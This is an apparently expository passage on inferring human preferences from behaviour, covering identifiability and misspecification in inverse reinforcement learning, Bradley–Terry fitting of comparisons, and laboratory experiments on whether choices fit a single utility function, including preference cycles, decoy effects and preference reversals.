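*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that Ng and Russell had already acknowledged in 2000 that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal for it. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the algorithm's designers, not from the behaviour. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone with a reward of zero everywhere would choose at random, so the zero reward does not fit every behaviour.

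Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return, which does not change their order. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if all courses of action take the same number of steps. The delivery robot loses 1 point for each of four steps and gains 10 on arrival. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, a direct delivery earns 14 but wandering about for 100 steps earns 100, so the robot should now avoid arriving.

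Potential shaping is a subtler change. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and pays the agent for moving to states with higher potential:

new reward for going from s to s′ = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards along a route, the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the potential is zero wherever a route can end, the totals for all routes from the same starting point change by the same amount, so the routes keep their order. For the robot, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination, with no discounting. The reward for a step forward is now 0 instead of −1, and the reward for a step back is −2. The direct route has a total reward of 10 instead of 6, and a route with one step back has 8 instead of 4. Someone who watches the robot drive straight to its destination cannot tell whether its reward function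 penalises every step or only steps in the wrong direction.

When outcomes are random, the reward can change in one more way without affecting how policies rank. If an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, rewards of 11 and −10 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 0, so an agent that maximises its expected return treats the two cases identically. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average, and multiplying by a positive number.

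In this setting, the Boltzmann rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. If people choose this way, and the observer knows β, the discount and how the environment works, unlimited data leaves only harmless ambiguity about the reward function.

The ambiguity is harmless only in that environment. Suppose the chance of winning rises to 90%. The risky action then has an expected reward of 8.9 if winning gives 11 and losing gives −10, but only 0.9 if they give 1 and 0. If another action always gives 2, a reward-maximiser would take the risk only with the first pair of rewards. An observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching the same person in several environments, here at several odds.

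### Comparisons based on summed reward

When people train an agent by comparing clips of its behaviour, each clip usually shows only part of a task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) finds that nearly all recent work assumes people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. The partial returns then serve as the utilities in the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1.

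Knox and colleagues prove that such comparisons can be insufficient to identify the optimal action. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to give a positive reward or −10. If the positive reward is 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is optimal. If it is 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and the safe action is optimal. A rater who compares single outcomes and never makes a mistake prefers the positive reward to 0 and 0 to −10 in both cases. Both cases therefore produce the same data, and no amount of it is enough to work out which action is better.

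The rater has given an ordinal ranking of outcomes, but a decision under risk requires a cardinal utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained cardinal utilities by asking people to compare gambles. Similarly, a rater who compares the whole risky action with the safe one reveals which is better.

In theory, noise also helps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the safe outcome over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100, so unlimited data would distinguish the two. But a company would need an enormous number of comparisons of this one pair, and the answer would depend on the model's exact assumptions about very rare errors, which nobody has good reason to trust.

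The proof also works without chance. In a second construction, an agent can finish a task by a one-step shortcut or a two-step detour. Suppose the shortcut has a reward of −10. If each detour step has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the detour totals −12 and the shortcut is better. A rater who compares single steps without error prefers a detour step to the shortcut in both cases.

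Two other problems remain even when raters make Boltzmann errors. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the predicted preference between clips of equal length, because both partial returns change by the same amount. But the same constant can reverse the goal of a task that ends on arrival, as in the wandering robot example. Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force all tasks to have a fixed length.

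Comparisons of clips that are one step long also cannot identify the discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or 8 on the next step. It should wait if γ is 0.9, because the 8 is then worth 7.2, but not if γ is 0.5, because it is then worth 4. Comparisons of single steps reveal at most the rewards, 5 and 8. The best-known applications to language models use one-step clips, so whoever trains the model has to get the discount factor from another source.

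### Comparisons based on regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of optimal. Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and Q(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and behaving optimally afterwards. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a). The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the preference model is

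P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret 2 − regret 1))).

In the gambling example with a win of 11, V is 0.5. The safe action has a regret of 0.5 and the risky action has none, whether it wins or loses. With a win of 9, the risky action has a regret of 0.5 and the safe action has none. The rater's preference now switches when the optimal action changes.

If nothing happens by chance, a clip's regret is the best return available at its start minus the sum of the clip's rewards and the best return available at its end. Suppose our robot, four steps from its destination, takes two steps towards it in one clip and two steps away in another. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The best return available at the start is 6. After two steps forward it is 8, so the regret is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0. After two steps back it is 4, so the regret is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4. In another example from the paper,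 one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip ends before the crash, while the scrape lowers the second car's partial return, so the partial return model favours the car that is about to hit the wall.

The regret model is identifiable in the sense that unlimited comparisons determine which policies are optimal. The proof has three steps.

1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The optimal clips therefore come out on top in the comparisons.
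2. The clips at the top contain every optimal action in every state, and together these actions determine the set of optimal policies.
3. Any reward that reproduces all the comparisons must put the same clips on top, so it must have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

This holds with or without errors, as long as raters prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time. But raters who make no errors give the same answers whether a win is worth 11 or 100, because the risky action is optimal in both cases. If the chance of winning then falls to 40%, the risky action is worth −1.6 with a win of 11 and 34 with a win of 100, and the agent cannot tell from the comparisons which applies.

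Comparing two clips by regret is also much harder for the rater than comparing them by partial return, which only requires judging what happens in them. To judge regret, the rater has to know what optimal behaviour would have been, which is hard in an unfamiliar task, and must not reward good luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The theorem is therefore a reason to ask raters to judge decisions, but it does not show that they do so. The regret model did, however, predict the choices of the paper's human raters better than the partial return model did.

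### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Both models assume that people more often prefer whatever is better by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

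Many combinations produce the same policy. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. If Alice wants money, she has calculated that her hand is probably the best. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she has taken his confidence as a sign that he has the two cards. In this hand, one reward is exactly the negative of the other.

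The same ambiguity exists for any policy, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann list several combinations that always work:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
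- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

If the true combination is a planner p and a reward function R, the reverse of both also fits the observed behaviour, because a planner that does with −R what p does with R behaves identically. In the Boltzmann rule, this means changing the sign of both the utilities and β. Someone with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1 makes each choice with the same probability as someone with utilities of −2, −1 and 0 and a β of −1, who tends to choose what they like least. Users of the rule avoid this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive.

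Watching the person in more environments does not help, because each combination already fits everything the person would do in any environment. The practical consequences could be serious. Whatever policy an assistant adopts without knowing the reward function, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object, and show that minimising it does not select the intended combination. Given the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a few extra lines can apply the planner to the reward and output the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into any one of the three combinations in the list. Each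 of those three therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so R and −R are about equally simple.

What counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended combination is very short. The theorem therefore applies only to languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length does not change the conclusion.

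Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended combination is much more complex than the ones in the list, so a preference for simplicity would select the wrong answer. In support, they note that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The result about R and −R does not need the conjecture, because even if the intended combination were the simplest, its reverse would be nearly as simple.

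### Ways to separate the planner from the reward

An observer can assume part of the planner and infer the rest. In the simplest version, the observer assumes the Boltzmann rule and leaves only β open. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. This works if the list of possible biases includes the ones people have. Otherwise, the observer will attribute any remaining mistakes to the person's tastes or to noise.

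Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks in which the reward is already known. If we assume that a chess student wants to win, the student's bad moves reveal how they plan and where they go wrong. We can then hold that planner fixed and infer what the student wants in other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues studied this approach in 2019. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people have the same biases in both kinds of task, and that someone knows the reward in the first kind without having inferred it from behaviour.

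Armstrong and Mindermann's reply is to add normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, which nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and they often agree. Since observation alone cannot produce these judgements, people must share some assumptions, and an algorithm could use the same ones. An appendix to the paper suggests another approach, looking at how the choice was made. If Alice's decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards, she wants money, and if it predicts Bob's hand from his behaviour and bets when she expects to lose, she wants Bob. But this only works if we can tell which parts of a brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

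All three replies use information from outside the observed choices. I read the theorem as showing that this is unavoidable, not as a reason to give up on inferring preferences. Few would dispute that people usually do not try to achieve the opposite of what they want, and this assumption rules out −R. Inference is harder when people disagree about the planner, for example about whether a smoker who keeps smoking wants to smoke or is addicted.

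### When the assumed model is wrong

In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that a misspecified model may predict a person's actions well while getting their values wrong. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts the behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong may predict less accurately.

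They also simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would either write it on the first day or never, because waiting only leaves them slightly worse off. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed for random errors but not procrastination was very confident that the writer did not care about the paper. A model that allowed for procrastination did not make this mistake.

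Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the model are tolerable. They consider an observer with unlimited data who picks a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The strict standard requires this reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while a weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
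|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None; the ranking is ambiguous even without errors |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong β |
| The person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

Of the three rules, the Boltzmann rule is the most robust to wrong assumptions about how people choose. Suppose someone has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for three options but chooses them 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers that the first option is better than the second by ln 7, or 1.95, and that the third is better than the second by ln 2, or 0.69. The observer correctly ranks the first option highest but reverses the other two. An agent using this ranking will provide the best option whenever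 it can, but will choose wrongly if only the other two are available.

The condition that people take the optimal action most often in every situation separates random errors from systematic ones. The procrastinating writer violates it on most days, as does anyone with a false belief that makes a worse option look better. The theorem therefore supports using the Boltzmann rule for people who are erratic but not for people who are biased.

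The observer also has to know the person's discount factor and how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about either, no model that ignores harmless differences between rewards can guarantee that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies. They find the result for discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

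Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁, while the correct one is γ₂. The observer can add any potential Φ to the inferred reward, because under γ₁ it makes no difference to behaviour. But if we compute the return with γ₂, the potentials no longer cancel completely. The shaping changes the return by

−Φ(s₀) + Σ γ₂ᵗ · (γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(sₜ₊₁),

where s₀ is the starting state and the sum runs over all steps t. If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, a state with a potential of 1,000 earns a spurious reward of 10, before discounting, each time the agent enters it. A larger potential produces a larger error, however close the two discount factors are.

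This standard may be too strict, since a slightly wrong reward may still be useful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how wrong the inferred reward is. Their measure removes differences between two rewards that don't affect how they rank policies, rescales both to the same size, and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and is never more than 1. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading, because a reward and the same reward multiplied by 100 are far apart but rank policies identically, while two rewards close to zero can be near each other and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

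These are worst-case results about what an observer could infer. An algorithm that prefers small rewards, for instance, would not add an unnecessary potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of the impossibility results no longer hold if the observer knows enough about the reward in advance, for example that only one transition earns anything. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which misspecified models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. An accurate model therefore seems worth having, even though a nearly accurate one can still lead to large errors.

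### People whose preferences change with time

In the models so far, people discount exponentially, so each additional step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. If k is 1, the whole plan has a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before buying, so it is better than going home. After buying, the rest of the plan has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

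What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward and discounting. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive person buy a membership and go home would conclude that the person does not mind spending money on memberships, or even likes it.

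Using the correct model prevents that mistake but does not make the reward identifiable. Skalse and Abate define a version of the Boltzmann rule for each of the three types and study tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all of these tasks, for any reward the person might have, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The theorem allows exceptions only when the two kinds of discounting give the same relative weight to the first delayed reward, which is 0.5 when k = 1.

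An assistant meant to help people carry out consistent plans would have to infer the reward from the behaviour of someone who discounts hyperbolically, then plan with exponential discounting. The behaviour does not contain enough information for that.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

The results on inverse reinforcement learning concern people who act in an environment. Chatbot companies mostly collect comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* what the fit produces when the comparisons do not follow the model.

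For every pair of answers, let p be the proportion of people who choose the first, and q the proportion that the fitted scores predict. The average logistic loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. It is zero when q equals p. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the real choices. If the real choices follow the model, the fit recovers them exactly. If they do not, the program still returns a score for every answer.

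If people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, no scores can reproduce their choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. When the data contains each pair equally often and all three scores start equal, the model predicts 50% for every pair. A beats B 20 percentage points more often than predicted, which pushes A's score up, and beats C 20 points less often than predicted, which pushes it down by the same amount. The effects on B and C cancel in the same way. Equal scores therefore minimise the loss, and because the loss is convex, no other scores do equally well, apart from those that add the same constant to all three.

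The fitted scores are the same as if people found the three answers equally good and chose at random. The average loss is 0.693, above the lowest possible value of 0.611 for these choices, but someone who looks only at the scores can't distinguish these choices from random ones.

The result also depends on how often the company compares each pair, not just on people's preferences. Suppose A and B appear together eight times as often as either of the other pairs. The best fit then puts A about 0.68 above B, with C halfway between them. It predicts that people will choose A over C, and C over B, about 58% of the time, but in both cases they actually make the opposite choice 70% of the time.

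Pooling the choices of people who are each consistent can produce a cycle. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Pooling consistent people cannot bring all three majorities above two-thirds, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them. If each majority is 70%, some individuals must be departing from a single ranking in a way that random utilities do not explain. Experiments are needed to determine whether people do this.

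A good fit does not prove that a utility exists either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model whenever, for a given question, the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources. For example, a company might take every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one. The model would fit these pairs perfectly even though nobody compared the answers. An answer's score would be the logarithm of how many times as often the strong chatbot writes it as the weak one does, so an answer the strong chatbot writes three times as often would score ln 3, or 1.10.

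### People who are still learning what they like

A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. Their early choices are poor evidence of their preferences, and an observer who assumes they already know what they like will draw the wrong conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a learner's choices but not how much they enjoy each one.

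They first assume only that the learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out what the learner likes best by predicting at every step that the learner's previous choice is the best one. The observer makes the same mistakes as the learner, one step later, plus at most one more for the first guess. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the learner likes everything else. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers no longer provides evidence about whether they prefer comedies or dramas.

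A learner may instead follow the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, using reward estimates that become more accurate over time. Such a learner keeps making errors, and how often it chooses each worse option shows how much worse that option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can estimate the rewards from the proportion of times the learner has chosen each option.

For example, suppose a viewer picks 30 films at random, 10 from each of three genres. The viewer then watches 270 more, of which 70% are thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% dramas. The totals are 199 thrillers, 64 comedies and 37 dramas. With β = 1, the estimated gap between thrillers and comedies is ln(199/64), or 1.13, while the true gap is ln(70/20), or 1.25. The effect of the first 30 films shrinks as the viewer watches more.

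The guarantee requires the observer to know β and to fix the sum of the rewards in advance, since choices reveal only differences between rewards. It also relies on the viewer's errors continuing to follow the Boltzmann rule, an assumption that Skalse and Abate show to be fragile. For the Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer can also guarantee good predictions of the best option.

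## Laboratory experiments on whether human choices fit one utility function

Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether one utility function fits a person's choices, because the experimenter can offer the same choice twenty times, or change one detail of a menu and keep everything else the same. They can show that people sometimes depart from a utility function. But most use small gambles or products described by a few numbers, so they are weak evidence of how often people do so in ordinary life.

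### Dividing money between two accounts

People come close to maximising a utility function when they divide a budget between two goods. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, 50 such choices each. In each round, a computer drew a line on a graph, and the subject clicked on a point on it to divide tokens between two accounts. If the line ran from 100 tokens in the first account to 50 in the second, giving up one token in the second account bought two in the first. The computer then picked an account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. For about half the subjects, the two accounts were equally likely to be picked, and for the rest, one was twice as likely as the other. At the end, each subject was paid for one round, at 50 cents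 a token.

The budget lines crossed often, so careless subjects had many opportunities to contradict themselves. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who chose at random. These averaged 0.60 on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions, and none scored above 0.95. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, the 2013 follow-up by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, reports that the 93 real subjects averaged 0.954 and that 60 of them scored above 0.95.

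Random choices can look consistent when there are few rounds. When Choi and colleagues simulated subjects who each made only 10 random choices, 20% never contradicted themselves and half scored above 0.90. Many earlier experiments used about that many choices, so their subjects' apparent consistency could have been luck.

The follow-up moved the task from the university to the internet, where 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands each made 25 choices. Their scores averaged 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. Scores varied widely. In slides on the study, Silverman (2015) gives a median of 0.930. A quarter of the subjects scored at least 0.998, while a tenth scored 0.676 or less. With 25 choices, 29% of subjects choosing at random would score above 0.90, so a high score is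 less impressive here than in the Berkeley experiment.

In the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found that older subjects scored 5.1 percentage points lower for consistency than younger ones, people with low incomes 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes, the less educated 2.6 points lower than the more educated, and women 2.4 points lower than men. In the version of the paper published in 2014, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, and this association barely changed when the researchers controlled for household income in earlier years. They interpret this association as evidence of a general ability to make decisions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not change anyone's consistency, so it cannot show that consistency makes people richer.

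Someone can also be consistent without choosing well. A subject who puts every token in the first account, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score, even though the second account is sometimes cheaper and just as likely to pay. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each subject's choices with the two accounts swapped. A subject who cares only about money should treat equally likely accounts alike, so the copy should not create contradictions. With it included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

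The Berkeley data also show what kind of utility function people were maximising, and for most of them it was not expected utility. Suppose the accounts are equally likely and the subject maximises the average of a smooth utility u. If one account is slightly cheaper, the subject should put slightly more in it, because the first few tokens moved there raise the average payoff and add almost no risk. Many subjects instead kept the two accounts exactly equal over a range of prices. Choi and colleagues fitted a function that allows this:

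U(x, y) = min(α·u(x) + u(y), u(x) + α·u(y)),

where x and y are the tokens in the two accounts and α is at least 1. When α is above 1, the worse outcome gets extra weight, and the subject keeps the accounts equal as long as neither price is more than α times the other. When α equals 1, the function is ordinary expected utility. Of the 80 subjects with usable data, 56 had an estimated α above 1. The median was 1.115, so the typical departure was small.

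A utility function fits these subjects' choices well, but the number it assigns to each division of tokens as a whole is not the average of the two payoffs' utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require.

### Cycles and changing rankings

No utility function can represent a cycle of preferences. Amos Tversky tried to produce such cycles in 1969 with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as shaded sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better chance when they compared the first and last gambles. He screened 18 students, selected the eight who seemed most likely to cycle, and showed them each of the ten pairs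 20 times.

Students' choices varied when Tversky asked the same question 20 times, so he counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it in most of the repetitions. By this rule, several students preferred each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, but preferred the gamble with the smallest prize to the one with the largest.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at the place closest to where she has just been teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the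 time, although her ranking on any given day is not cyclical. The effect is the same as pooling the choices of people with different rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, the triangle inequality. If a person always has some transitive ranking, which may change from one occasion to the next, then for any three options

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

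This is because every ranking that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. The professor just satisfies the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c 70% of the time violates it, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. This person's majority choices are transitive, so it is possible to pass either test and fail the other.

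Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data and to many other studies of people and animals. They found violations about as often as false alarms would occur at the usual 5% level. Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications of Tversky's experiment supported him, but *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies did not reproduce his pattern.

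This defence of transitivity weakens the case for latent utility. If the professor's ranking changes with the day of the week, no single set of utilities describes her, even though a set exists for each day. The triangle inequality is also easy to satisfy, even for someone who never has a transitive ranking. A person who follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A on half the occasions and the reverse cycle on the other half chooses each option 50% of the time in every pair, which satisfies the inequality.

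*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The method extends a 2021 result.

1. Let v be the strength of someone's preference for x over y, negative if they prefer y. On each occasion a random term with an average of zero is added to v, and the person chooses x if the total is positive.
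2. The further the total is from zero, in either direction, the faster the choice. Choices of x made within one second are therefore the occasions on which the total was above some level z, and choices of y made within one second are those on which it was below −z.
3. Suppose that, whatever time limit we apply, the person has chosen x at least as often as y within it, and for some limits more often. Then the total lies beyond every level at least as often on the side of x as on the side of y, so its average is positive.
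4. The average of the total is v, so the person prefers x.

A majority of choices alone does not establish this. If someone chooses x slowly 60 times and y very quickly 40 times, the 40 choices may reflect a strong attraction to y that outweighs a weak but more frequent attraction to x. But if the time condition holds for all three pairs in a cycle, noise of this kind cannot explain the cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments with gambles. In a rough preliminary check, they counted how often majority choices formed a cycle and checked whether every choice in the cycle was faster than the participant's median. In the first experiment, participants violated transitivity in 21% of the possible cycles on average, and 54% of these violations involved only fast choices. In the second, the figures were 15% and 90%. Using the formal test, they also attributed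 a substantial proportion of the violations to real cycles. In a typical case, the reverse of Tversky's pattern, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance to get the original prize back.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard the evidence as conclusive, but it depends on the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. If some people answer quickly out of habit, for instance by looking only at the prize, a fast choice may not indicate a strong preference. Even so, their result makes it hard to dismiss all cycles as noise, as the earlier reanalysis had suggested doing.

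### Options that change the rest of the menu

The Boltzmann rule makes implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical, as with the two poems. In economists' standard example, two-thirds of commuters drive and a third take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Under the rule, the odds of driving against taking the red bus stay at two to one, so half the commuters will drive and a quarter will take each colour of bus. Repainting the buses would thus make a quarter of the drivers switch to the bus. Presumably, though, two-thirds of commuters would still drive and a sixth would take each colour of bus.

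The problem is clear without an experiment. It arises because the Boltzmann rule gives each option its own independent noise, although whatever makes someone dislike the red bus on a rainy morning makes them dislike the blue one too. The standard fix in economics is a nested logit model, which lets the two buses share part of their noise. If each bus has a utility of 0, the model treats the pair as one option with strength 2^λ, where λ is 1 if their noise is independent and close to 0 if it is nearly identical. Driving has a strength of 2. With λ = 1, the share of drivers is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. With λ = 0.2, it is 2/(2 + 1.15), or 63.5%, and as λ approaches 0, it approaches two-thirds.

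But shared noise cannot explain every menu effect. In any random utility model, an option that has the highest total among three also has the highest total when one of the others is missing. Adding an option can therefore never make an existing option more likely to be chosen in these models.

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option can make people more likely to choose one of the options they already had. They asked students to choose among products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described by two numbers. For example, one beer might cost $1.80 and have a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Neither is better in both respects. A third beer that costs $3.00 and has a rating of 70 is clearly worse than the $2.60 beer, but not clearly worse than the $1.80 one, because it has a higher rating. Hardly anyone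 chooses the third beer, but adding it can increase the share of people who choose the $2.60 beer. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the third beer a decoy.

Dozens of studies reproduced the attraction effect before several researchers questioned how general it was. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suggest that it may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. The effect did not typically appear when people tasted drinks, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room and only the price was a number. They argue that it is easy to notice that one option beats another when both are described by numbers, but not when people compare tastes or pictures. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction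 Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 classes of product, and found a reliable effect only 11 times.

A reply, *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argues that these failures are unsurprising because a decoy can work only if people notice that another option dominates it and have no stronger reasons for their choice. For example, someone who hates the wallpaper in one hotel room will not change their mind because a third room is added. The reply maintains that the effect is common in well-designed studies and real markets, particularly when price is one of the attributes.

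Both sides accept that the decoy effect occurs when comparisons are easy, and one clear case refutes every random utility model as a general account of choice. The failures to replicate matter more for predicting purchases, because they suggest that a model without decoy effects will often be adequate for options that people see or taste.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

If a utility function represents someone's preferences, that person should rank two options the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often do not. One of their gambles gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. Another gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85.

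Many people preferred to play the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher in every pair where they chose the safer one. These choices and prices contradict each other. Suppose Ann chooses the safer gamble but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5.00. If the prices are correct, she finds the safer gamble exactly as good as $3.50 and the riskier one exactly as good as $5.00. Since she prefers $5.00 to $3.50, she should have chosen the riskier gamble.

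The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were to blame. Participants might not have taken hypothetical questions seriously, or might have named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. In 1979 Grether and Plott designed experiments to rule out such explanations. Without incentives, participants who chose the safer gamble priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. With real money at stake, the figure rose to 70%. Participants who chose the riskier gamble priced the safer one higher only 13% of the time with incentives. Random errors alone would not produce such a large difference between the two rates.

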